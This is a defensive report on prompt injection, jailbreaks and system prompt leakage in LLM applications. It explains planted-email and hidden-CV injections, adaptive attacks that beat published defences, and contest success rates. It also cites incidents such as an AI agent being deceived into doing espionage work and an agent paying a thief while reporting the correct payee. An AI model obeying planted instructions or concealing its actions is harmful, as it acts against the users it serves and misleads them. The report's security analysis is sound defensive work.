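# Prompt Injection, Safety Filter Bypass and System Prompt Leakage in Deployed LLM Applications

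## The attacks and the systems they target

Prompt injection, safety filter bypass and system prompt leakage are three kinds of attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system that generates text in response to text and underlies products such as ChatGPT. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. In a safety filter bypass, better known as a jailbreak, someone obtains output that the model's training or the filters around it should have blocked. System prompt leakage is the disclosure of the hidden instructions a developer gives the model. All three work through ordinary language, so they often take little technical skill.

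These attacks matter more as companies connect LLMs to email, customer records and payment systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for LLM applications, according to the trade publication SC Media. It is less clear how well the published attacks work against the products that banks, hospitals and government offices run, and how much attention they deserve compared with older threats such as phishing and ransomware.

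### One request through a bank's assistant

An LLM application is a product that sends a user's input, along with other text, to a language model and uses the model's output to answer the user or take an action. For example, a bank might offer its customers an assistant that runs on a language model. A customer who has linked her email account to the assistant asks it to find today's invoice from her builder and schedule the payment for Friday.

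The bank's developers had already written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer normally doesn't see. It gives the assistant its role and tone, lists the subjects it should decline, explains which tools it can use, and states that customers may transfer at most $5,000 a day. When her message arrives, the application's code joins it to the system prompt and the earlier conversation, and sends the whole text to the model.

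The model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to search her email. The bank's ordinary code runs the search and adds the invoice to the text. The model processes this longer text and outputs a second request, for the payment tool, with a payee, an amount and a date. The code schedules the payment and adds a confirmation, and then the model writes the reply that the customer reads. Developers use the term "agent" for an application that can take actions through tools in this way.

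Everything the model reads at once is its context. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, list five ingredients, and the bank's assistant has them all:

| Part of the context | Who wrote it in this example |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The bank's developers |
| Conversation history | The customer and the model |
| User's message | The customer |
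| Retrieved content | The builder, or anyone else who can send her an email |
| Tool results | The bank's systems, which may pass on text that other people typed |

These authors do not deserve equal trust, so developers try to rank them by labeling each message with a role, such as system, user or tool. A system instruction should outrank a user's, and a user's should outrank anything in a retrieved document. But *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that the labels are conventions. The model receives all the parts as one stream of text, has to learn the ranking in training, and can fail to follow it.

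The harm a failure can cause depends on the tools the model can use. Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who named the attack, contrasts two cases in his collected posts, *Prompt injection*. Someone who subverts a translation app might get it to talk like a pirate, which harms nobody. A personal assistant that can search and send email is more dangerous because its output has effects in the world. The bank's assistant is like the second case. The bank's code, not the model, moves the money, but it acts on the model's output with the customer's permissions.

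### What each attacker wants, and from where

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A bank's customer, for example, types instructions meant to override the bank's own, perhaps to make the assistant promise a loan rate that the developers told it never to quote. Anyone with access to the chat window can try this, as Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. The injected request need not be harmful in itself. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues say an injection succeeds if the system prompt sets an original task, *t*ₒ, and the model instead completes a different task, *t*ᵢ, that the user brings. By that definition, an attack succeeds if a model assigned to summarise a book gives the user a cheesecake recipe instead.

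Users who attack a company's chatbot can embarrass the company. In 2023 a Chevrolet dealership's sales chatbot accepted an offer of $1 for a new Tahoe and called the deal legally binding, and the vendor withdrew the bot. But a customer who attacks her bank's assistant mostly gains control over her own session. The attack becomes serious when the assistant has more access than she does, for instance if it can access every customer's records and only a sentence in the system prompt restricts it to hers.

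In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker never opens the bank's app, but plants instructions in content that the assistant will later read for someone else. Here that could be an email made to look like the builder's invoice, containing instructions to send the payment to another account or the customer's statements to an outside address. The customer makes the same request as before. If the model treats the planted text as an instruction, the bank's code carries it out with her permissions.

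*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) classifies the ways of delivering injected text. An attacker can publish it on a page that a search tool is likely to fetch, send it by email, or trick the user into pasting it into the chat. The text can also be invisible to people. When the researchers tested the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge, hidden instructions on the page open in the browser affected the model. Brodt and colleagues note that indirect injection also scales in a way that direct injection does not, since one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

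The same thing can happen without an attacker. In 2024, Willison described a demonstration chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life in the voice of a gerbil. Its search step had fetched software release notes that included an example prompt for making a model play a gerbil.

In a safety filter bypass, the user tries to get output that the model's developers trained it to refuse or that separate filters are meant to block. For example, a customer of the bank might try to get its assistant to write a convincing fraud letter. The letter would harm whoever receives it, and the exchange would hurt the bank's reputation if it became public, but the bank's accounts would not be at risk.

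Willison argued in March 2024 that such embarrassment was the most common risk from jailbreaks, and he doubted he had heard of one that had enabled a real crime. That judgement is now out of date, since the incidents that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues collected include a 2025 espionage campaign against roughly 30 technology companies, banks and government agencies. State-sponsored hackers convinced Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that they were a legitimate security firm, and the agent then did 80–90% of the work.

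In system prompt leakage, the attacker, again usually the user, wants the developer's hidden instructions or something contained in them. Nayan and colleagues count an exact copy, a near-verbatim reconstruction or an equivalent one as leakage, whether it comes from one question or many.

People disagree about how much a leak matters. Nayan and colleagues treat the protected parts of a system prompt as a sensitive asset, since they may hold a company's proprietary logic as well as its safety rules. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, by contrast, advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control, and notes that users can work out many of its rules anyway by watching how the application responds. In OWASP's example of a banking chatbot, an attacker who learns the $5,000 limit gains very little if the bank's payment system enforces it. If the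 limit exists only in the system prompt, the leak shows the attacker which sentence to override, and the bank's real mistake was to put the limit there. Leaked passwords and access keys are more clearly harmful, because whoever reads them can use them elsewhere. According to the internet company Akamai, OWASP's 2026 edition widened the entry into a category called Hidden Context Exposure, which makes sense because users don't see much of the other context either.

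An attacker can use one attack to prepare for another. OWASP describes an attacker who first extracts a system prompt that prohibits certain actions and then uses prompt injection to get around those prohibitions. If the model refuses to follow the instructions in a planted email, the attacker also needs a jailbreak. No jailbreak is necessary if the instructions only request something the assistant does every day, such as forwarding a document. Prompt injection can also bypass safety rules, because developers often write them into the system prompt, where an injection can override them. Willison cites the restrictions on image generation in ChatGPT as an example. Nayan and colleagues caution that success at one of these goals does not establish success at another. For example, a model that reveals its system prompt may still refuse to write a fraud letter.

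### Where the terms came from, and how authors divide them

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside, an early experimenter with language models, posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a passage that contained a contrary instruction. The model followed the instruction in the passage, even after Goodside added a warning about such tricks to the prompt. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection".

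Willison took the term "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting a user's input into it, and an attacker types input that the database then executes as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

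His post already covered prompt leakage, with an example in which GPT-3 returned its instructions along with a translation. A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that replied to mentions of remote work, and within days of the post, strangers got it to disclose its instructions and post absurdities.

In all these examples the person typing was the attacker. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described attacks in which the attacker is someone else, and named them indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated the technique on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own applications built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They also wrote that an attacker could use it to steal data, commit fraud, break into connected systems, spread malware, distort the information a user receives, or make the application useless. They demonstrated some of these attacks and projected others for products that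 hardly existed yet.

Since then, the use of these terms has changed. Willison calls an attack prompt injection only when an application has joined trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else. He uses jailbreaking to mean an attack on the safety filters of the model itself. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as successive steps of a single attack, in which injection gets the attacker's text into the context and jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal to act on it. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues define jailbreaking as the subset of prompt injection that aims at harmful output. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks, and its 2025 version separated direct from indirect injection more clearly. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes how an online exchange involving Goodside, Willison and Greshake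 led its author to revise his view.

Willison warns that a company may buy a "prompt injection" detector that was trained on jailbreaks. Such a product might block a request for a napalm recipe but let through an email containing instructions for the assistant to forward the latest sales figures, because that request doesn't look dangerous out of context. In research, a reported success rate for "prompt injection" may likewise refer to either jailbreaking or actual prompt injection.

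The rest of this report names attacks by the attacker's goal and position. Prompt injection means overriding the developer's or user's instructions. It is direct if the attacker is the user, and indirect if the attacker plants text for someone else's application to read. Safety filter bypass, or jailbreak, means obtaining output that the model or its filters should refuse. System prompt leakage means disclosure of the system prompt, or of information in it, by any technique. A single attempt can fall into more than one of these categories.

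### The threats used for comparison

Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to get people to reveal a password, open a malicious file or send money. It is a common route to initial access, the step where an attacker first gets into a system.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files, usually by encrypting them. The criminals behind it demand payment to restore the files and often threaten to publish stolen copies.

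Privilege escalation occurs when an attacker who is already inside a system gains rights that its owners did not grant, such as administrator rights. Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking because they reason that a jailbreak unlocks restricted abilities in the model, but this report uses the ordinary meaning.

Critical sectors are the services whose failure would endanger life, public order or the economy. They include healthcare, finance, government, energy and water.

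### Kinds of evidence, and what "reproducible" has to mean

Claims about these attacks rest on seven rather different kinds of evidence:

- Theory reasons from how language models work. It can explain why an attack should be possible, but not how often one succeeds.
- In a controlled test, researchers attack a model or a mock application under conditions they have set, and count the successes.
- Measurements of live products apply the same counting to applications that the public can use.
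- A case report describes a weakness that someone found in one named product, often with the vendor's response.
- Observations of real attacks come from web pages, emails and company traffic. They catch adversaries "in the wild", though they may record only attempts.
- Sector studies test or survey the applications of one field, such as medicine or banking.
- Incident records document harm that has already happened, provided that somebody noticed it and reported it.

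An attack is reproducible in production if it succeeds repeatedly on a live product and someone other than the finder has verified this. A single piece of evidence rarely establishes all three.

Repetition matters because language models are not deterministic. A badly written database program gives the same result each time it receives the same input, whereas Brodt and colleagues class the outcomes of prompt injection as variable. A single screenshot therefore shows only that an attack worked once. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tried to extract a random code from the system prompts of several hundred models. They write that each success shows that a model ranked a user's request above its system instruction "at least once", and they do not infer that the model would consistently give up sensitive data. An attack that can be repeated may still succeed only rarely. A planted email that works one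 time in a hundred makes a poor demonstration, but it is useful to an attacker who can send ten thousand of them.

Limiting the scope to live products excludes a lot of research. A model that a researcher queries directly lacks the input filters, permission checks and payment limits of a bank's application, any of which might stop the attack. It also lacks the application's tools, without which an injection may be unable to do damage. Tests of bare models can therefore overstate or understate the risk in the finished product.

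Independent checking is the hardest to obtain, partly because vendors keep updating their models and filters. Any particular jailbreak becomes less effective over time, as Brodt and colleagues observe, while the underlying weakness persists. The vendor may have fixed the product by the time a finding becomes public, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the attack. The vendor's own confirmation is then often the best check available. A later failure to repeat the attack shows only that that particular attack no longer works.

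## Why language models confuse data with instructions

Vendors can block individual prompt injections, but it is doubtful that anyone can remove the underlying weakness from the kind of model in use today. A comparison with SQL injection helps explain why. SQL injection has a similar cause, but programmers learned to prevent it completely.

### How programmers fixed SQL injection

Many websites keep their records in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's website has a box for searching past payments by payee. A careless program pastes whatever the customer types between two quotation marks in an SQL command, then sends the result to the database as a single piece of text. The database parses the text, working out which parts are commands and which are values to look up. If an attacker types a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the quotation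 mark ends the payee's name early and the database executes the SQL after it, which can give the attacker the entire database.

With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder for the payee's name. The database parses the command and fixes its structure. The program supplies the name only after that, and the database inserts it as a value. Because parsing is already over, nothing in the name can become a command, so programmers don't have to recognise malicious input.

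Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, see the same pattern in other old attacks. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker's data spills into memory that controls what the program does next, and part of the remedy was to make memory that holds data non-executable. They conclude that structural defenses like this one worked better than trying to detect attacks.

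### Why a model has no equivalent

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads them to expect a similar fix.

The post gives the example of a recruiter's application that tells a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, and then adds the candidate's CV. One candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate's data has become an instruction, much as the payee's name did in the database.

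To prevent this the way a parameterised query does, the developer would need a slot for the CV whose contents the model can read but never obey, and language models have no such slot. A model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. That sequence contains the recruiter's instruction, the CV and any labels that mark where each begins. No parser separates the commands from the values. SQL's grammar makes this separation possible, as Narisetty and colleagues note, but an English sentence can be an order in one place and a quotation in another.

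Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that appear inside a CV, mark the CV as data, or scan it for suspicious text. David C describes all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't inherently make it. These measures can make an injection less likely to work, but researchers have already broken a dozen published defences of these kinds.

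Models' internal activations provide some evidence for this account. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read these activations, to detect which role, such as user or tool, a model assigns to a passage. Across four model architectures, the style of the passage determined the role the probes detected, and the official role tags did not reliably separate the roles. A model may therefore treat an email written in the style of a user's request as if it came from the user.

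Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the argument into a proof. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "send" gets the same embedding whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Suppose that someone looks at one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with each equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can achieve is

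*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best method of telling them apart is wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same calculations that determine tool calls, and that no finite amount of training can cover every way of encoding the same content. They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that an attacker's choice of encoding never changes its tool calls.

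The proof is weaker than it sounds. The initial embeddings clearly overlap, but a model's decisions depend on later representations, which also reflect a token's position and context. Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap too, without deriving it. Training might make the overlap very small, and the theorem doesn't quantify how much would remain. It also doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave the authorisation of tool calls to ordinary software. The proof therefore supports only David C's more careful claim that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection was.

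Even perfectly separating instructions from data might not prevent prompt injection. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The difficulty is telling whether the approval is real, not spotting a hidden command. An agent that ignores all such statements will refuse legitimate refunds, while one that believes them will pay anyone who makes one up. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that every fixed rule has this problem, because an attacker can always invent circumstances in which the forbidden action would be appropriate. Their argument assumes that the agent can't check the claim. This particular attack would fail if the agent could look up the approval in the finance department's own records.

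### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them. The bank's assistant becomes one when it acts on a stranger's fake invoice with the customer's permissions. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba et al., 2026), a survey of web security, puts prompt injection in the same category as confused deputy attacks.

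Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by, for example, replacing the program's general authority with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each grant specific rights to one object. A request then succeeds only if it includes the right token. This requires the program to track who made each request, which a language model can't do reliably because anything in its context can influence anything it outputs. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable".

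The post therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker who can get text into the model's context can use any tool the model can use, and to ask what the worst result would be. It recommends putting limits in ordinary software, where the model's output can't change them, and logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. It adds that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may not be a good use for an LLM. By that reasoning, a bank might let an assistant that reads customers' email prepare a payment but not send one.

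The post is an expert's argument based on how models work, and it contains no measurements. But its main recommendation doesn't depend on the strongest version of that argument. A bank that can't tell whether its model will be fooled once in a hundred times or once in a million still has reason to limit what the model can do.

### When confusion leads to theft

A model that confuses data with instructions is not always dangerous. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three features that together let an attacker steal data. The agent can read private information, it takes in text that a stranger may have written, and it can pass information to someone outside. The bank's assistant has all three because it can retrieve the customer's statements, read email from strangers and send email.

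Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, but it is often hard to find every route by which data can leave. An application can leak data by loading an image from a web address, because the address can contain the stolen text. A link that the user clicks can leak data in the same way. Willison reports that vendors have usually responded to such attacks by closing the route the data took, which protects customers but leaves the model just as easy to confuse.

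A vendor also can't control which tools its users combine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A user might connect one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages, and create the dangerous combination without noticing.

Willison's test covers data theft, but other harms require fewer conditions. A planted invoice could get the bank's assistant to pay the wrong account without any private data leaving the bank. An injected instruction might make an assistant delete an important email. David C's question about the worst use of the available tools also covers these cases.

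### Limiting the damage from outside the model

If models will keep confusing data with instructions, developers can try to build the rest of the application so that the confusion does less harm. Many have little choice because they use hosted models. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of injection in CV screening, notes that the strongest evidence for separating instructions from data comes from specially trained models, and that a team using a hosted model can't retrain it.

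The simplest rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and David C recommends it. For example, a stranger who can email the customer has no right to make payments from her account, so once the assistant has read the stranger's email, it shouldn't have that right either.

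Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a computer proof checker to prove a formal counterpart of this rule. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if it can leak only what the twin would also leak. This definition allows intended disclosures, such as sharing the user's free times with people who ask for a meeting. Dongol shows that an agent is secure in this sense if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the application has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call.

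If an agent reads a stranger's email, then reads a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an injected call can send the secret out before that ability is removed. The theorem holds only if the agent fixes its plan in advance, each injection triggers at most one tool call, and the moment at which the model follows an injection doesn't depend on the secrets. It covers only leaks, not other harms such as a payment to the wrong account.

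The rule can block legitimate tasks. The bank's customer asked her assistant to read an invoice and pay it, but under a strict version of the rule, the assistant can no longer pay once it has read the invoice. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call would trivially pass the security test, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

The bank could ask the customer to approve the payment. But if her approval covers whatever the agent sends next, an injected call can use that approval before the intended call goes through, as Dongol shows with an email agent. Approving the exact contents is much safer if the customer reads them, but people who approve many actions get tired and may approve a bad one. Outside text has to lead to an action in tasks like this, which Narisetty and colleagues call the "deepest open problem" for such defences.

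#### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways of building an application that meets this standard or comes close.

| Pattern | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
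|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Developers must foresee every useful request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside text | An injection can still alter the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can still distort the answer about itself |
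| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | The reading model can still produce false or manipulated text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, which then runs on the outside data | An injection can still alter the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The reply may ignore details that the user mentioned |

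Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these patterns to ten kinds of application. In CV screening, a separate model can read each CV and fill in a fixed form with details such as years of experience. Ordinary software or another model then ranks the forms. A candidate who hides text in a CV can still get a better score than it deserves, but can't change anyone else's score. For a chatbot that passes on a doctor's diagnosis, they suggest removing the patient's messages before the model writes up the result. This makes it harder for a patient to manipulate the chatbot into misreporting what the doctor said, but the explanation also responds less to what the patient said.

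They describe these drawbacks but don't measure them. They also acknowledge that the patterns work by preventing an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as these agents depend on current language models.

#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system published in 2025 by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this approach further. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry it out. For the bank's customer, the program might find the builder's latest email, extract the account number and amount, and schedule a payment. A second model, which has no tools, extracts these details from the invoice. Because the planning model never receives the invoice, nothing in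 the invoice can add a new step, such as emailing the customer's statements to someone.

An injection could still make the reading model return the wrong account number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes more generally that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even if the agent follows no outside instruction. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and checks it against security policies before a tool runs. For instance, the bank could forbid payments to an account number that came from an email unless the customer had already saved it as a payee. Somebody has to write those policies, and a strict one will block some payments to honest builders.

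The tracking can also miss the influence data has on which lines of a program run, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus*. Suppose a program marks every invoice as routine and changes the mark to "urgent" only if a certain word appears. When the word is missing, the line that changes the mark never runs, so the mark keeps its trusted label even though it depends on what the invoice says. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that labels every value, and used a computer proof checker to prove that information can't bypass the labels except through whether a program finishes.

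Another gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, protected three agents individually with CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never obeyed it, but pasted the summary containing it into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email too. Passing outside data between agents through a separate channel stopped every such attack in their benchmark.

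#### What these designs cost in practice

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of office, banking and travel agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the kinds of injection that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, but the system used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

The loss in completed tasks can be far larger. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks that require a change of plan along the way, for example because a checkout page has an instruction to log in first. CaMeL blocked every attack on these tasks but completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. This is roughly what one would expect, because CaMeL fixes its program before it sees any data. In AgentDojo, only 6 of 97 tasks require a change of plan. An organisation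 that wants to estimate how many tasks CaMeL would leave unfinished should probably start by checking how often its own tasks require such a change.

Stronger models lose less performance when they use CaMeL. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of tasks agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the strongest two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures still occurred because the agents had to commit to a program before seeing the data.

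Progent, another design, leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools of this type, tested it on a small open model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they had adapted to it did no better, but they caution that this attack may have been weak. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the application made about 15 times as many calls to language models.

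*INFUSE* (2026) found that Progent lowered usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models for which it had figures. It also tested a simplified CaMeL-style control, which hardly changed the attack success rate. This is only weak evidence about CaMeL itself, because the simplified version only checked commands and left out the separate reading model. It does suggest that developers can't count on getting CaMeL's protection from one part of its design.

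### Why theory can't supply a success rate

The weakness is common to all models that read instructions and data in one sequence, but attacks on them succeed at very different rates. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their benchmark without CaMeL, planted instructions succeeded in 36.1% of 949 attempts against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.5. Narisetty and colleagues found that success also varied by task within a single undefended model, from 58% of attempts on Slack tasks to 19% on banking tasks and none on office tasks. In the office task they examined closely, the user had only asked for information, and the model just answered the question.

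GPT-5.5's score doesn't refute the theory. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have worked, and they cite a large public competition in which attacks on every frontier model tested succeeded at least some of the time. There is good reason to doubt that a complete fix is possible inside current models. But the theory is compatible with an attack that works half the time and with one that works once in ten thousand attempts, and a bank can't use it to determine whether criminals are trying either.

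## Controlled tests of prompt injection

Researchers measure how often prompt injection works by attacking models and agents under controlled conditions, and their results vary widely. In a large public contest in late 2025, participants succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of their attempts, depending on the model. In an October 2025 study, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the dozen published defences tested. These rates differ largely because the tests counted different things and allowed attackers different amounts of effort.

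### How a test is built

A controlled test of prompt injection needs a legitimate task, a planted instruction, a success criterion and a number of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the contest. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of one marketing message in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a different message, about an important contract deadline, as read and leaves it out of the summary.

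The criterion for a successful attack is easy to get wrong. Suppose a planted invoice tells the bank's assistant to pay a thief, but the assistant pays the builder, as the customer asked. A program that checks only whether the assistant used the payment tool will record a successful attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) found an attack success rate of 21.7% when it counted every use of the tool the attacker wanted, but 1.2% on the same agent runs when it also checked the details of each call.

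The number of attempts matters just as much, since an attacker who fails once can usually try again. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, therefore reports the share of scenarios broken at each limit on attempts instead of a single rate.

Tests also differ in whether the attacker can respond to failure. In a static test, researchers run the same list of known attacks against every system. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the result of each attempt and adjusts the attack to the defence.

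### What happened when attackers could adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences target prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. Most of the 12 defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

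| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful output | 96–98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
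| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

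The automated attacks all use the same kind of loop. A program proposes some text to plant, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the more promising attempts to write new ones. In one version, a language model suggests variations and a second model scores them from 1 to 10. In another, the researchers also trained the attacking model on its own results, with 32 sessions of five tries for each case. Against Data Sentinel, this attacker did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and rapidly improved them.

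Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge and found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

#### Why static and adaptive tests disagree

AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Success rates can be this low in static tests because the designers of a defence often know the attacks in advance, and may train the defence on similar examples or adjust it until those attacks fail. A real attacker will look for attacks that the defence was not trained or adjusted to stop.

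Many of the texts that got past detectors didn't look harmful, and some resembled ordinary office policies. A detector strict enough to catch these would also block many genuine messages. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also concluded from its own early experiments that evaluations need to be adaptive, because new attacks can work on systems that resist known ones. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, published its account.

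Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for detectors, the detector's confidence score. Their percentages are therefore closer to the share of cases in which a persistent, well-informed attacker eventually finds a successful attack, and do not mean that nine out of ten real attacks would get past these defences. The researchers still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

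The study also does not show how well designs that limit an agent's actions would hold up. None of the 12 defences works like CaMeL, which tries to keep a fooled model from doing damage. They mostly try to keep the model from being fooled, or to detect when it has been.

### Public contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the late-2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. It lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. According to Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The participants didn't know which model was which, so a company's reputation couldn't influence them.

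In 18 of the contest's 41 scenarios, the agent used tools, for example in shopping, healthcare or finance. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface by reading screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. Most attacks had to pass two checks. Software verified that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked that the agent's reply to the user did not reveal the attack. The second check matters because users tend to read only the reply, so a customer whose bank's assistant pays a thief but reports paying the builder has little reason to look further.

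In total, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of roughly 19,600). Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents, in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because they came from real coding sessions, which resemble the material developers use in safety training.

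The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model often worked on other models too. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes in wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that the models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions, which is consistent with the theory.

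These contestants had advantages that a criminal would usually lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the measured rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test attackers who adapt over several turns to what the agent does.

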